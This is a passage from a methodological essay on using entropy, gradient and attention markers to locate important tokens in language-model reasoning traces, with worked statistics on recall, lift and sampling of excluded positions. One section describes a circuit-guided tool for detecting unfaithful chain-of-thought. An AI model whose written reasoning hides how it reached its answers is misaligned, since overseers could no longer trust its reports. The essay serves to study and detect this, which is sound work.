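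Another reply is to replace tokens instead of deleting them. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) used a second language model to write replacements that kept the text natural. This produced consistent rankings of attribution methods, but they differed significantly from the rankings obtained by erasing or masking tokens. Basu and Chakraborty filled the gaps with words from other examples. For Llama-3.2 on sentence pairs, this reduced attention's win rate from 86.4 to 42.6 but left the gradients' win rate almost unchanged, at 83.4. So the better marker depended on how the researchers removed the tokens. However, their replacements can be as odd as the deletions, as when one review became "gorgeous a seductive an".

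These replies make deletion tests more credible, but the disagreement is large enough that a result from one type of deletion is weak evidence. Resampling avoids this problem for reasoning traces because the model writes the alternative itself. Macar and colleagues found that resampled replacements can have large effects where handwritten ones have almost none.

### Gradients and fixation times

Studies of human reading offer a different kind of support for gradient-based attribution. *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency* (Wu, Bolliger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 study in which Nora Hollenstein and Lisa Beinborn masked each token of a sentence in turn and measured how sensitive the model's prediction of the missing token was to the others. They added up the gradient sizes for each token and found that the total correlated strongly with how long people looked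 at that token. *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance* (Morger, Brandl and colleagues) found strong correlations in German, Dutch, English and Russian. But first-layer attention also correlated strongly with eye movements in all four languages, so the agreement is not specific to gradients.

Wu and colleagues gave models the same task as the readers, either judging the sentiment of film reviews or identifying relations between people and things in encyclopedia sentences. They included models that generate text and repeated the test with random weights. The table shows the average rank correlation between gradient size and fixation time within a sentence.

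| Model and task | Random weights | Pretrained | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base, sentiment | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2 large, sentiment | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| OPT, sentiment | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 base, relations | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 large, relations | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| OPT, relations | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Training clearly increases the agreement, so the gradients reflect something the models learned. Word length is a likely explanation for the correlations with random weights, because Wu and colleagues add up the gradients of all the tokens in a word. Long words tend to have more tokens, and people look at them longer. The correlations don't control for word length or frequency, so they don't show how much gradients would add to the standard baseline in reading research.

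They also compare a model with an average reader. For BERT, a model that sees the whole sentence at once, the correlation was 0.61 with fixation times averaged over readers but averaged only 0.41 with individual readers.

Even close agreement with human readers would not show that gradients find the tokens a model relies on. Basu and Chakraborty compared the words people marked as important with those attribution methods selected in three language models. The overlap between the two sets had almost no correlation with the win rate in the deletion test (below 0.04 in every model). With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak relationship but not a strong one.

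## Using a marker to choose where to inspect

A marker can correlate strongly with importance and still be a poor guide to where to look. Suppose half the tokens in a trace have no effect on the answer, most of the others have a small effect, and 20 have a large one. A marker that ranks all the tokens with an effect above those without one, but orders each group at random, has a rank correlation of about 0.8 with importance. But a researcher who inspects the top fifth of its ranking finds, on average, only eight of the 20 tokens with a large effect.

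### Recall, precision and lift

To use a marker as a search tool, a researcher sets a threshold and inspects only the positions that score above it. These are the flagged positions. Three numbers describe how well the search works:

recall = important positions flagged / all important positions

precision = important positions flagged / all positions flagged

lift = precision / share of all positions that are important

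Consider an invented trace of 4,000 tokens with 20 forking points.

| | Forking point | Other position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 786 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 3,194 | 3,200 |
| Total | 20 | 3,980 | 4,000 |

The marker's recall is 14/20, or 70%, and its precision is 14/800, or 1.75%. Since forks make up 0.5% of all positions, the lift over chance is 3.5. A random 800 positions would contain four forks on average, so the marker helps, but the researcher still has to inspect about 57 flagged positions for every fork. A marker that flags a fifth of the tokens can have a lift of at most 5, even if it flags every fork.

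*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern in real traces. It compared high-entropy tokens with "planning tokens", which belong to phrases that direct the strategy of a solution. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, so the lift was between 1.7 and 3.3. Fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. The paper defines planning tokens by their role in the text, so the comparison doesn't show how many of them change the answer.

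### Checking the positions a marker leaves out

Researchers can calculate precision from the positions they inspect, but recall also depends on forks at positions they did not inspect. Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a case. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, they had found 20%. Their precision was 79%, so they could not tell from the documents they retrieved how many they had missed.

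The remedy is to test a random sample of what the search left out. Suppose the researcher resamples at 200 of the 3,200 unflagged positions and finds no forks. The 95% upper bound is the fork rate p at which a sample of 200 would contain no forks only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/200 = 1.5%

Up to 48 forks could therefore remain among the unflagged positions, and the marker's recall could be as low as 14/62, or 23%. If the unflagged positions contained six forks, a sample of this size would miss all six about two times in three. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, the researcher would need to test about 1,260 unflagged positions.

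A low rate of missed forks is also weak evidence that the marker works, because forks are rare. Only 0.19% of the unflagged positions are forks, but the rate would be only 0.5% if the marker had flagged nothing. For the same reason, Grossman and Cormack warn against relying on this percentage, which lawyers call elusion.

It is tempting to estimate recall from all the positions tested so far, but this overstates it if most of them were flagged. Medical researchers call the problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical screening program for 500 patients:

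| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling each group up to its full size reduces this to 57%. The corrected figure is unstable when the sample contains few missed cancers. If the 40 biopsies of patients with negative scans had found two cancers instead of five, it would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%.

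In the invented trace, finding no forks among the 200 unflagged positions gives an estimated recall of 100%. Finding one gives 47%, because one in 200 scales up to 16 in 3,200, and finding two gives 30%. No result gives the true figure of 70%, so reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single estimate. Pooling several traces narrows the range. If a researcher tests 200 unflagged positions in each of 20 similar traces and finds no forks, the upper bound falls to about 2.4 missed forks per trace. Any forks found need a second test with new rollouts, because noise in resampling produces false ones.

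The random sample should also include flagged positions that the researcher inspected and dismissed. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of electronic discovery specialists, describes a June 2026 study by the firm Redgrave. In the study, a document search seemed to have 100% recall because a sample of the documents the software had discarded contained nothing relevant. When an expert reviewed a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the search had classified each document, estimated recall was 64%. Human reviewers had seen the missing documents and wrongly marked them as irrelevant. A researcher who dismisses a real fork because of noisy rollouts makes the same kind of mistake, and checking only the unflagged positions can't reveal it.

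### A tool that filters tokens before tracing circuits

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, use a marker to make a slow analysis affordable. Their tool tries to detect unfaithful reasoning, meaning a trace that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. It compares the written sentences with circuits from inside the model, and since tracing circuits for every token would take too much memory and time, it first selects a few tokens in each sentence:

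1. It calculates next-token entropy throughout the sentence and discards the tokens below a chosen quantile.
2. It replaces each remaining token with an alternative and lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence.
3. It scores the token by how much the replacement changes the meaning of the sentence and the model's prediction of what follows.
4. It increases the scores of high-entropy tokens, keeps the highest-scoring tokens and builds a circuit from them.

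The scores in steps 3 and 4 are

necessity = λ × change in meaning + (1 − λ) × change in prediction

importance = necessity × (1 + β × entropy)

The tool measures the change in meaning as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two sentences, and the change in prediction as a Kullback-Leibler divergence. It rescales necessity and entropy to between 0 and 1 before combining them. The experiments set β to 0.5, so entropy can raise a token's score by at most 50%.

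The tool classified 69% to 78% of traces correctly on four question sets, better than any of the methods Shen and colleagues compared it with. It traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than an older circuit method, which ran out of memory on two of the sets. Average accuracy was 75.5% with both signals, 69% when only the replacement test selected tokens and 65.5% when only entropy did. Combining the signals seems to help, but Shen and colleagues did not compare this selection with the same number of randomly chosen tokens. That comparison matters because *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* found that entropy was no better than random choice for selecting sentences.

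The replacement test can correct the entropy filter's false alarms. If the model gives both "so" and "thus" substantial probability, the entropy may be high, but swapping the words changes little, so the token gets a low score. The test can't recover a token that the filter has discarded. In the *TIDE* trace with the claim that 37 is divisible by 4, for example, entropy at the error was very low. Replacing the wrong word would probably have changed what followed, but a tool that discards low-entropy tokens would probably not test that word.

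Each step also loses some of the important tokens. If the filter keeps 70% of them and the replacement test detects 80% of those, the combined recall is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. The replacement test probably misses some plans, because it checks only the current sentence and the prediction immediately after it, while a plan may affect the answer much later.

Filtering within each sentence does have the advantage of keeping some tokens from every sentence. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) found that the highest-entropy tokens in a whole trace tend to cluster in a few narrow segments. In one example, the top four tokens were all in the same small part of the reasoning, while choosing by the average entropy of sentences gave more widely spread positions.

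### What never appears in the findings

Researchers who inspect only uncertain positions can draw conclusions only about those positions. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), for example, took the five highest-entropy positions in each response, tried three alternative tokens at each and generated ten continuations from every alternative. A position counted as a fork if more than half the continuations from any alternative ended in a different answer. This removed false alarms such as a choice between "company" and "company's", but the method never tested any other position, so it could find at most five of the 20 forks in the invented trace.

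The study then used the forks to compare training methods on a task where models decide whether two numbers in company reports refer to the same fact. A model first trained on human-written explanations had forks at words related to the task, such as "different" and "annual". Models trained in other ways had more forks at words such as "but", "if" and "because". The study concluded that the first model had learned the task's reasoning pattern better. This may be true, but the training could also have changed where the model was uncertain. If another model made the same comparison confidently, the comparison would not appear among its forks.

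The choice of marker can also change which kinds of words seem important. Wang and colleagues found that connectives rank high by entropy, but *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) chose forking points by a measure of the model's confidence and found mostly variables, operators and digits. A researcher who inspects only high-entropy tokens will miss most numerals, so they may see many changes of plan but few of the calculations that carry them out.

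Missing confident errors is a more serious problem. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) notes that low-entropy tokens mostly carry out routine steps but that some are overconfident mistakes. In *Beyond the Fork*, a student's blog post, Cui (2025) looked for such mistakes in more than 300,000 tokens by comparing a 3-billion-parameter model with a stronger one. Tokens where the smaller model was confident and the stronger one strongly disagreed were more common in wrong answers. But many of the highest-scoring tokens were formatting marks or words such as "To" and "First", so part of the disagreement may be about style.

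Resampling at random positions would not reveal these errors either. Let p be the probability of the token the model wrote. The probability of an answer before that token is an average over the token and its alternatives, which gives

change in P(answer) = (1 − p) × [P(answer | this token) − P(answer | another token)]

If a token's probability p is 0.99, choosing it can't change the probability of any answer by more than 0.01, even if every alternative would have led to a different answer. To find a confident error, a researcher has to force a different token there and see whether the answer changes, so a random check should include some forced replacements as well as ordinary resampling.

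The formula also narrows the search for forks. A researcher looking for changes of at least 0.2 can exclude every token with a probability above 0.8, provided the rollouts use the same temperature as the probabilities. If this removes 2,400 of the 3,200 unflagged positions in the invented trace, finding no forks in a sample of 200 from the remaining 800 lowers the upper bound on missed forks from 48 to about 12.

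### Comparing the options

The table shows four options applied to the invented trace, assuming 50 rollouts for each measurement of the answer distribution. Testing a flagged token takes one measurement before it and one after. The rollout counts leave out the extra rollouts needed to rule out false forks.

| Option | Rollouts | Forks found | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker alone | 0 | 14, among 786 other positions | Six forks, with no sign of how many |
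| Marker, then resampling at flagged positions | 80,000 | up to 14 | The same six, again with no sign of how many |
| The same, plus 200 random unflagged positions | 100,000 | up to 14, and occasionally one more | Most of the six, but with an upper bound on their number |
| Every fifth position, then the positions between any two where the answers differ | about 44,000 | up to 20 | Small changes, and changes that cancel out within five tokens |

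Evenly spaced positions work best here because a fork usually has a lasting effect on the distribution of answers, so the researcher can notice the change a few tokens later and work back to its source. The researcher can also compare each measurement with the ones before and after it. The spacing has to be small, since Bigelow and colleagues missed forks when they sampled only every sixteenth token. None of these options finds confident errors without forced replacements.

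A marker is more useful when the detailed inspection is work like building a circuit, which a researcher can't repeat at hundreds of positions. The marker then needs high precision among its top few positions, and a recall of 70% over 800 positions is little evidence of that. The researcher could first use evenly spaced resampling to narrow the search to a few short stretches, then use the marker to choose which token to study in each. To describe how a model reasons in general, the researcher also needs to inspect some randomly chosen positions, because the marker's selection isn't representative.

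### What a study should state

To judge a marker-led search, readers need to know the marker, the threshold, which positions the search excluded and what a random check of those positions found. Few of the studies above report all of this. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* gives its full settings but reports no check of the excluded positions. Shen and colleagues list settings for each dataset, but these don't include the entropy threshold or the number of tokens kept per sentence.

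*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, although its method is meant to improve answers rather than explain them. The method generates text in blocks of 192 tokens and rewrites parts of a block only if entropy exceeds a threshold somewhere in it. They report that 56.7% of blocks in answers to a programming benchmark stayed in the low-entropy range. They also compared the answers with those from a slower method that skips no blocks. When each rewrite stayed within the current block, they could not distinguish the two sets of answers by the probabilities the model assigned to them. This supports skipping low-entropy blocks when generating answers, but doesn't show that those blocks are free of confident errors.

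An adequate statement for the invented trace would be: "We flagged the 800 positions with the highest next-token entropy (above 0.67 nats) and excluded the other 3,200. Resampling found 14 forks among the flagged positions and none among 200 randomly chosen excluded positions, so up to 48 forks may remain and recall may be as low as 23%. We did not test for confident errors."
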